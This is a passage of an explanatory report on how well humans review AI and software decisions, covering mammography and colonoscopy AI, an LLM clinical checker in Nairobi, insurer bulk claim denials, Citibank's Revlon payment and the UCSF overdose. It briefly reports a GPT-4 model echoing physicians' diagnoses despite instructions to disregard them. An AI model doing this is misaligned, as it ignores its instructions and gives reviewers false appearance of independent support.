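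If radiologists often acted on false marks, we would expect extra recalls without extra cancers. But we can't tell from the totals of recalls and cancers whether that happened, or whether radiologists also searched the unmarked areas less carefully. Researchers paid little attention to such questions at the time. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) note in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* that many studies had examined the software's accuracy but had largely overlooked how clinics used it.

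### Two large studies of newer screening software

Newer software has done much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the software gave the radiologists decision support, so its assessment could influence theirs.

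*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. Before the reading began, the viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI gave no opinion on the remaining examinations.

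| | MASAI, AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the recall figures for MASAI cover the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim was to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure.

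PRAIM's figures are less certain because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read each examination. Before adjustment, the AI group's advantage in detection was smaller (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and its recall rate was higher than the control group's (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

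More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they did not need. In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which makes a benefit more likely.

### Why better detection does not reveal the catch rate

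Suppose radiologists would find 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women without AI, and the AI alone would find 6.7. If the radiologists copied the AI on every examination, their detection rate would rise to 6.7 without their catching any of its errors. The rate rose by the same amount in PRAIM. Radiologists could also reach 6.7 by finding many cancers that the AI missed but wrongly dismissing some of its correct alerts.

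The radiologist's own check matters most when the AI underestimates the risk. *Performance across different versions*, a study of past mammograms from Norway, found that 55% of interval cancers and about 13% of cancers detected at screening scored below 10 on the version of the software used in MASAI. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read those mammograms.

Interval cancers could help estimate how often radiologists catch this kind of error. Researchers would take all the women with cancer whose examinations the AI had rated as low risk and calculate what share of the cancers radiologists had found at screening. The estimate would still be approximate, because some interval cancers are not yet visible at screening.

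In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal". PRAIM did not establish how many visible cancers they missed in those examinations. Their catch rate was 50% if they missed another 20, but only 10% if they missed 180. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count later cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

The control group's results suggest that the tag may have made radiologists less likely to find these cancers. The AI also assessed that group's mammograms, but no radiologist in the group submitted a report through the AI viewer. Radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations the AI considered normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20.

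A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the comparison does not adjust for differences between the radiologists. The AI group also did not seem more willing to dismiss these examinations, since radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of them to a consensus meeting. Radiologists did read "normal" examinations faster than those the AI did not classify (a median of 16 seconds against 30), but the "normal" ones are probably also easier to read.

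### How radiologists answered the safety net

The safety net alerted radiologists when the AI's assessment differed from a decision they had already made. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of cancers that the radiologist who saw the alert had been about to pass as normal.

That 48% is only an agreement rate, but we can roughly estimate the catch rate for false alarms. If none of the women behind the 1,156 rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists rejected 57% of the 2,029 false alarms. If 100 of those women had cancer, radiologists rejected 55% of the false alarms, but the false-override rate would rise from zero to 33% (100 of 304 correct alerts). Without follow-up, we therefore can't tell whether the radiologists were exercising good judgement or discarding many useful warnings.

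Accepting a false alarm did not necessarily lead to a recall, because a consensus meeting came next. At least 536 of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall. If all the rejected alerts were false, the radiologist and the meeting together stopped about 83% of false alarms before recall. A hospital that adopted the software without the meeting would lose part of this protection.

Human review looks least efficient for examinations that the AI tagged "normal". In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women with these examinations and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether radiologists should keep reading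 them depends on how many needless recalls, and how much of their time, one early cancer diagnosis is worth.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

How many errors a reviewer catches depends partly on their skill without AI, which regular use of AI could weaken. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in Poland, using colonoscopies performed without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was available and in 22.4% after they had become used to working with it.

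Neither set of examinations used AI, so the AI's own performance can't explain the fall in detection. But this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group of endoscopists who never used AI, so other changes over the period could explain it. Patients may have become healthier on average, or endoscopists busier. Clinics may also have tended to use AI, once it was available, for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Detection in the remaining examinations would then have fallen even if the endoscopists were as skilled as before.

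A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
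|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they were using it. Neither group performed significantly differently before and after using it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients where necessary. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in Poland corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below that range.

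The Norwegian study is therefore evidence against a loss of skill as large as the Polish figures suggest, at least after brief use of AI. Each endoscopist aimed to perform only about 100 colonoscopies with AI, and longer use might have a different effect. The inexperienced endoscopists were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

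AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

Endoscopists using AI also remove more harmless growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps, which rarely matter. Some endoscopists may be accepting the AI's marks too readily, but anyone who sees more polyps of every kind will also remove more harmless ones.

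### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician decides first and an LLM checks the decision. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As a clinician fills in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red response. Green means no concerns, and clinicians can choose whether to open a yellow response. They must acknowledge a red response, which appears as a pop-up, but can then keep or change their decision. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool, a child who needed a specialist "would have just gone home".

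*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with those who didn't. Penda had in effect assigned the tool to half its clinicians at random. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

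Clinicians often ignored the warnings at first. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the AI's last response on at least one part of the visit was red. The AI also assessed the records of clinicians without the tool, but didn't show them the results. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the red pop-ups were changing little. The reduction in treatment errors during the first month was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then fixed technical problems, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

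The share of visits left in red measures how often clinicians disagree with the AI, and a clinician can reduce it to zero by obeying every warning. By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians were leaving almost nothing in red. That is good if the warnings are right, and Penda's staff had judged them to be of generally high quality. But the physicians who read the records found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, and a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment was. Rewarding clinicians for clearing red warnings could therefore have led some to abandon sound decisions.

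The AI also missed errors. Physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where its last response on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where its last response on diagnosis was green. These percentages are rough, because two physicians reading the same record agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. The percentages also combine both groups of clinicians, so they don't show whether seeing a green response made anyone less careful.

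### A catch rate from routine care

A later randomised trial at Penda counted how clinicians responded to warnings that were wrong, which most studies of deployed AI do not do. The trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and rated both the advice and the clinician's response. The table gives the counts from the paper's diagram, which traces the alerts from one rating to the next.

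| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The panel considered 42 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians did not follow 17 of them, a catch rate of 40%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 55%. Clinicians partly followed another 16. If they took only the harmless part of the advice each time, the catch rate would be 79%.

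Clinicians could tell good alerts from bad to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe or inappropriate alerts and 22% of the 918 that were definitely or mostly safe. But they still rejected about 12 good alerts for every bad one, because good alerts were much more common. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 clinician responses unjustified, and in 701 of these the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all. By the panel's standards, underuse of the AI's warnings was a much bigger problem at Penda than automation bias.

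Those standards may have been too favourable to the AI. The panel considered only 18 of the clinicians' 232 rejections of the advice justified, whereas Korom's physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. Korom's physicians did not know about the AI, but the panel had to read the AI's advice to rate it and may have been influenced by it, as a clinician might be. The two groups also answered different questions, so we can't be sure the AI's influence explains the contrast.

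Clinicians may have ignored alerts partly because of when they appeared. When Penda tested an early design that checked the record only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the next steps and were uncomfortable changing them. Penda moved the checks earlier, but they still come after the clinician has made a decision. PRAIM's safety net also alerts radiologists only after they have made a decision, and they rejected about half of the alerts. Deciding first protects people from copying the AI, but it probably also makes them slower to accept the AI's advice when it is right.

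The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Written diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. Unlike clinicians in Korom's study, those in the trial had no new incentives to use the tool, which may have limited its effect. The tool may also have improved clinicians' written records more than the care they gave.

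### What a record of edits leaves out

Many hospitals and clinics can easily count how often clinicians edit a record after receiving AI advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did this for an earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians had made no changes to their documentation in 917 of the 1,469 records (62%).

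To calculate a catch rate from these records, we need to know what clinicians did in the 115 harmful cases specifically.

We also need to agree on which recommendations were harmful. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases from the same version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations had been harmful by the auditors' standards, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in 1,000. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or examined different kinds of cases.

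A clinician who leaves an AI-drafted note or patient message unchanged has accepted it, but an edit does not prove careful review, since a clinician who changes the greeting may still have missed a wrong dose. Measures of accuracy and satisfaction also do not show how well clinicians check AI output. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports an evaluation of another LLM tool, used for 550 newborns in Kenya. Experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partially correct, and 92% of users found it useful, but these figures do not show what staff did with the remaining 10% of recommendations.

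## Cases of approval without effective review

Trials and operating records mostly give averages, so we need individual cases to see how a particular wrong decision gets past the people who are supposed to stop it. These cases tend to become public through leaks, lawsuits or an institution's own admission. Well-documented examples come from insurance, banking and a hospital. Some of the software involved was too simple to count as AI, but in each case a person had to approve something that software had proposed or prepared.

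### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The records concerned PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier. PxDx is essentially a list of tests and treatments, each matched with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it appropriate. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial. Many states require an insurer to have one of its own doctors review a claim before denying it on medical grounds, so the marked claims go to Cigna's medical directors for final confirmation.

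Former Cigna employees said that the company's medical directors signed these denials in batches, without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that it took about 10 seconds to submit 50. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February of that year.

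The average could conceal only a few careful reviews. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, reported that Cigna's target for reviewing requests to approve expensive treatment in advance was four minutes each. At four minutes per review, all the time the medical directors spent on PxDx would have covered only one claim in 200.

The doctors' speed also made the system profitable. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a medical director examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore been paying many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so reviewing each claim properly would probably have cost more than the denial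 saved.

Nicholas van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients affected. His doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed the deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test not "medically necessary" in a letter signed by the medical director who had rejected 121,000 claims. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

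Van Terheyden's medical file would have shown the bone pain that prompted the test, and a doctor who signed without opening the file could not have known about it. But the second doctor cited his records and still reached the same conclusion, so opening the file does not guarantee a different decision. The independent reviewer also pointed out that the test had confirmed the deficiency, which nobody could have known when van Terheyden's doctor ordered it.

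Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was incorrect that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The records show how many cases each doctor handled, and former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approved automatically or how many of the denials were wrong. The evidence for rubber-stamping is strong, but it does not show what share of the system's errors the doctors caught.

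### What the lawsuits have and have not established

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had failed to review their claims individually as state law requires. Cigna called the suit "highly questionable" and said that it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case against Cigna proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denied benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their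 treatment. Patients may struggle to tell which process led to a denial when the letter says little more than "not medically necessary".

Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and was facing a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for representing a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026. The court had previously scheduled the trial for November 2027.

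UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two deceased patients filed the suit in 2023, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Both patients were enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to older people. The families allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and ended coverage too early, leaving them to pay for care.

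UnitedHealth's insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the surviving part of the case concerns whether the company broke that promise. UnitedHealth says the plaintiffs rely on a "faulty premise", because it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that dispute for later in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

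Even if UnitedHealth is right that physicians made every decision, they may not have reviewed the predictions effectively. A physician who signs whatever the tool suggests still makes the decision. UnitedHealth could therefore win the contract dispute without anyone establishing how often its physicians caught the tool's mistakes.

The court's order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool that company developed, nH Predict, in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that the additional denials were wrong or that the tool caused them. UnitedHealth could have adopted stricter policies at the same time, and a reviewer who scrutinised every file could also have denied more claims under them.

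Some of the documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help answer these questions. They cover whether nH Predict's designers intended it to replace physicians' judgement, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations about care, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The court did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. The public record does not yet show what UnitedHealth's physicians saw before they signed or how long they spent on each case, although the leaked records and former employees revealed both for PxDx.

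In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which defences UnitedHealth could use. The plaintiffs claim that they overpaid for their insurance, so UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence more than a year too late. The courts had not yet decided, in this case or in the Californian suit against Cigna, whether the plaintiffs could represent a wider class or whether the companies' reviews were adequate. Meanwhile, several states have passed laws on how insurers may use AI.

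### Citibank's three approvals

Review can also fail when people look at what they are approving, as it did when Citibank mistakenly paid the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. No AI was involved, but the case helps test whether several layers of approval make a decision safer. Its facts are better established than those of the insurance cases because Judge Jesse Furman heard evidence at a trial and published detailed findings in February 2021.

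On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay lenders about $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the entire loan of about $894 million, which was not due until 2023. The bank required three people to approve such a payment: a "maker" who entered it, a "checker" who reviewed the entry, and a more senior "approver".

To send out only the interest using Flexcube, the bank's loan software, staff had to record the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal Citibank account. Lowenstein's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's article on the ruling, describes the screen on which the user directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account.

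According to the judge's findings, Citibank's manual required staff to enter the internal account in three fields, named "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal". The checker and the approver both mistakenly believed that this was enough, and the approver wrote in his reply that the principal was going to the internal account.

Before the payment went out, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker would have expected this warning even if the entry had been correct, and he continued. In Citigroup's 2022 trading error, by contrast, the warnings responded to the trade itself.

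The approver mentioned the field he had checked, so he might well have refused if the maker had left it blank. He was therefore not rubber-stamping in the strict sense, but his review could catch only an error he knew about, and a different one occurred. The same was true of the checker, so the two extra reviewers added almost no protection against that mistake, as expected when reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

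More time would probably not have helped either, because all three people were confident that they understood the software and had no reason to use the time to read the manual. A display of the total about to leave the bank would have been more useful. The total was about 115 times the interest due, which a reviewer could notice without knowing Flexcube. Staff found the error the next day in a routine review of transactions. The approver at first blamed a software malfunction, which suggests that he still believed the entry had been correct.

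Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million. They argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had no reason to believe a sophisticated bank would make such a large mistake. Judge Furman ruled in their favour. In September 2022 an appeals court unanimously reversed his decision because the debt was not yet due, as Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* reports. The appeal ruling depended on who was entitled to the money, not on how three people approved the payment.

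### An antibiotic order at UCSF

In July 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 39 antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, later interviewed those involved and reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The hospital has acknowledged the overdose.

The patient was in hospital for a colonoscopy and needed a dose of Septra, an antibiotic. Because he weighed less than 40 kg, hospital policy was to calculate his dose from his weight, and the resident physician ordered 5 mg per kilogram. This came to 193 mg, but the tablets contained 160 mg, so the pharmacist asked the resident to enter the order again as 160 mg.

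She typed "160", but the unit was still set to milligrams per kilogram. For a patient weighing 38.6 kg, the software calculated

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

which is 38.6 tablets of 160 mg. The order was rounded to 38½.

The software warned both the resident and the pharmacist about the dose, and both went ahead. The resident was used to such alerts. *The Doctor*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, describes them as a constant nuisance, set off even by routine doses of Tylenol for a child with a fever. The pharmacist, who had to approve every medication order on the children's wards, expected to see the number he had just asked for, and he did. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), Wachter explained that they saw the right number but missed the wrong unit.

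The order then went to a dispensing robot, which packed the tablets as instructed. Before UCSF had the robot, a technician would have gathered them by hand and a pharmacist would have checked the result. With the robot, technicians only sorted the packages by location and put them in a bin, the pharmacist told Wachter in a passage quoted by the technology blog Rough Type. A person counting out 38½ tablets for one patient might well have asked why, but the robot had replaced counting by hand.

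The nurse who received the tablets had doubts about the dose. The World (2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months, and that she considered asking the head nurse but decided not to. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the head nurse was busy. The nurse scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the system confirmed that 39 was the intended number. She wondered whether the patient was in some kind of research programme, then unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him. Some hours later he felt numbness and tingling and then had a seizure, but he recovered.

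Lack of time does not fully explain her decision, since unwrapping 39 tablets takes a while. Calling the pharmacist or checking the recommended dose would have revealed the error. The barcode scan could not reveal it because it only compared the tablets with the order, which was wrong.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP Canada Automation Bias and Automation Complacency* (2016) describes a similar case in Canada, in which a nurse gave a patient insulin because a scan indicated that the patient, drug and dose were all correct. She felt uneasy afterwards, checked his records and found that his usual dose was 10 units. She then tested his blood sugar and gave him glucose in time to prevent serious harm. Both nurses suspected that something was wrong, but they went ahead first because of the scan.

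### Why the reviewers failed

The bulk denials at Cigna and the overdose at UCSF call for different remedies. If former employees have described PxDx accurately, Cigna's medical directors had 1.2 seconds per claim and could see only the software's result, so they could not form their own opinion. Showing them the patient's file or giving them four minutes per claim would achieve little on its own, so a company would have to make and pay for both changes.

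All the information that people at Citibank had depended on the same belief about what the "principal" field did. At UCSF, each person had a reason to trust someone else's check. The resident knew that a pharmacist would review her order, and the pharmacist had told her what to enter. The nurse knew that both of them had approved it. Such trust is often justified, because pharmacists catch many prescribing errors, but it is dangerous because everyone may rely on a check that someone else has not properly made.

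The scan probably made the nurse trust the order more than she should have. She had seen the order for 39 tablets, then a package with that number, then a scan confirming it. The package and the scan both came from the order, so they added no evidence that the dose was right, even though they looked like separate confirmations. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

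The UCSF case is the clearest example of automation bias, since the nurse had evidence against the dose and followed the system anyway. The Citibank failure was mostly ordinary error, because the reviewers misunderstood the software and saw nothing they recognised as a warning. PxDx, as former employees describe it, is designed so that reviewers approve its recommendations without examining them. Training people to trust computers less might have helped the nurse, but would have done little for the reviewers in the other two cases.

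### Why these cases cannot show how often review fails

We know about the Revlon payment because it was enormous, and about the overdose because UCSF let Wachter publish it. Smaller mistakes of the same kind may never have become public, and we seldom hear about the ones a nurse or approver stopped.

Investigations of serious accidents also tend to find that several safeguards failed, as Wachter notes in an excerpt published by Longreads. He uses the psychologist James Reason's comparison of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigations would find this whether the safeguards were good or bad. Suppose one hospital puts each order through four independent checks that each miss 10% of errors, and another hospital's four checks each miss 90%. One error in 10,000 gets through at the first hospital, and about two-thirds get through at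 the second. An investigator who studies a single overdose at either hospital will find that all four checks failed.

Knowing that the dose was wrong can make the nurse's hesitation look like an obvious reason to stop, and Wachter conducted his interviews after everyone knew the outcome. But nurses may often feel slightly uneasy about doses that turn out to be correct.

Insurers cannot tell from appeals alone how many of their denials are wrong, because few patients appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. If 50 out of 1,000 patients appealed and 40 won, the insurer would know that 40 denials were wrong and 10 were right, but it would know nothing about the other 950. The share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. In practice, even fewer patients may appeal. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that US insurers issued more than 49 million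 denials in 2021 and that customers appealed against only about 0.2% of them.

Counting reported incidents has a similar weakness. If a hospital's staff report fewer medication errors than last year, the hospital may have become safer, or its staff may have become less willing to report. *Medication Safety Technologies*, a PSQH interview on patient safety, describes this measurement problem as "extraordinarily important" for choosing policies that work. An insurer could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of its denials, including those nobody appealed, and giving the full files to doctors who do not know what the software recommended.

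## Trials of ways to make reviewers check

A remedy for automation bias can make reviewers more willing to override the AI, or better at telling its wrong recommendations from its right ones. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if they report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. A hospital or bank also needs to know how much time the remedy takes. Few trials report both the separate results and the time.

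### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes users think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues compared such features with ordinary explanations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people tended to trust and like a design less the better they performed with it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and a hospital can't assume that all its reviewers enjoy it.

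Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied whether people judged photographs of skin before or after seeing an AI's prediction. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was wrong about two images. In another, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each of 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two or three. Some participants answered first and then saw the AI's prediction. The others saw the prediction first, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden.

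The order changed final accuracy by about half a percentage point for the public and about two points for physicians. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the result for physicians is compatible with a difference of up to nine points.

Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, because participants who saw the prediction first seemed to defer to it more. They classed a participant as deferential if the participant was right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. This is weak evidence of deference, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI. At that rate, a physician who never saw the AI's prediction would have about a 78% chance of getting two given images wrong (0.885²), and could count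 as deferential for that reason alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can have a drawback. They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. They instructed the model to analyse each case independently and then write a synthesis of its own opinion and the physician's, showing where the two disagreed and what evidence bore on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them.

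Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 16. They also took less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

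The AI scored 87% by itself, so physicians who gave it more weight had a good chance of doing better. Because Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its advice, the trial shows how much worse physicians do when they decide first and the advice is mostly right, but not how much deciding first protects people when the advice is wrong.

The group that answered first gives some idea of the harm. After these physicians saw the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). In total they gained 102 points and lost 13. That 8% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard found for negative consultations in older studies, although a lower score here did not always mean a switch from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

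The AI may also copy the physician. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. When the physician answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. This happened despite instructions to the model to disregard the physician's answers. A physician may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for fully independent support. Developers could prevent this by having one copy of the model analyse the case without receiving the physician's answer and a second copy compare the two opinions.

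Everett and colleagues credit their design with the improvement, because physicians in the 2024 trial of an ordinary LLM had gained almost nothing on the same cases. But greater familiarity with AI could explain some of the difference, since 32% of the physicians in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. The new trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't separate the two explanations.

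Correct advice may also have less influence when it arrives late. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. This fits what happened in Nairobi, where clinicians who had already decided rejected many good warnings. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation therefore makes most sense when the AI errs often, or when missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct recommendation.

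### Written reasons and the public

If reviewers knew why the AI had made a recommendation, they might notice when its reasons were bad. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of four displays. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction, some similar images with the same diagnosis, and some an explanation by an LLM. The table shows how many percentage points the public's accuracy changed by after they saw each display.

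| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
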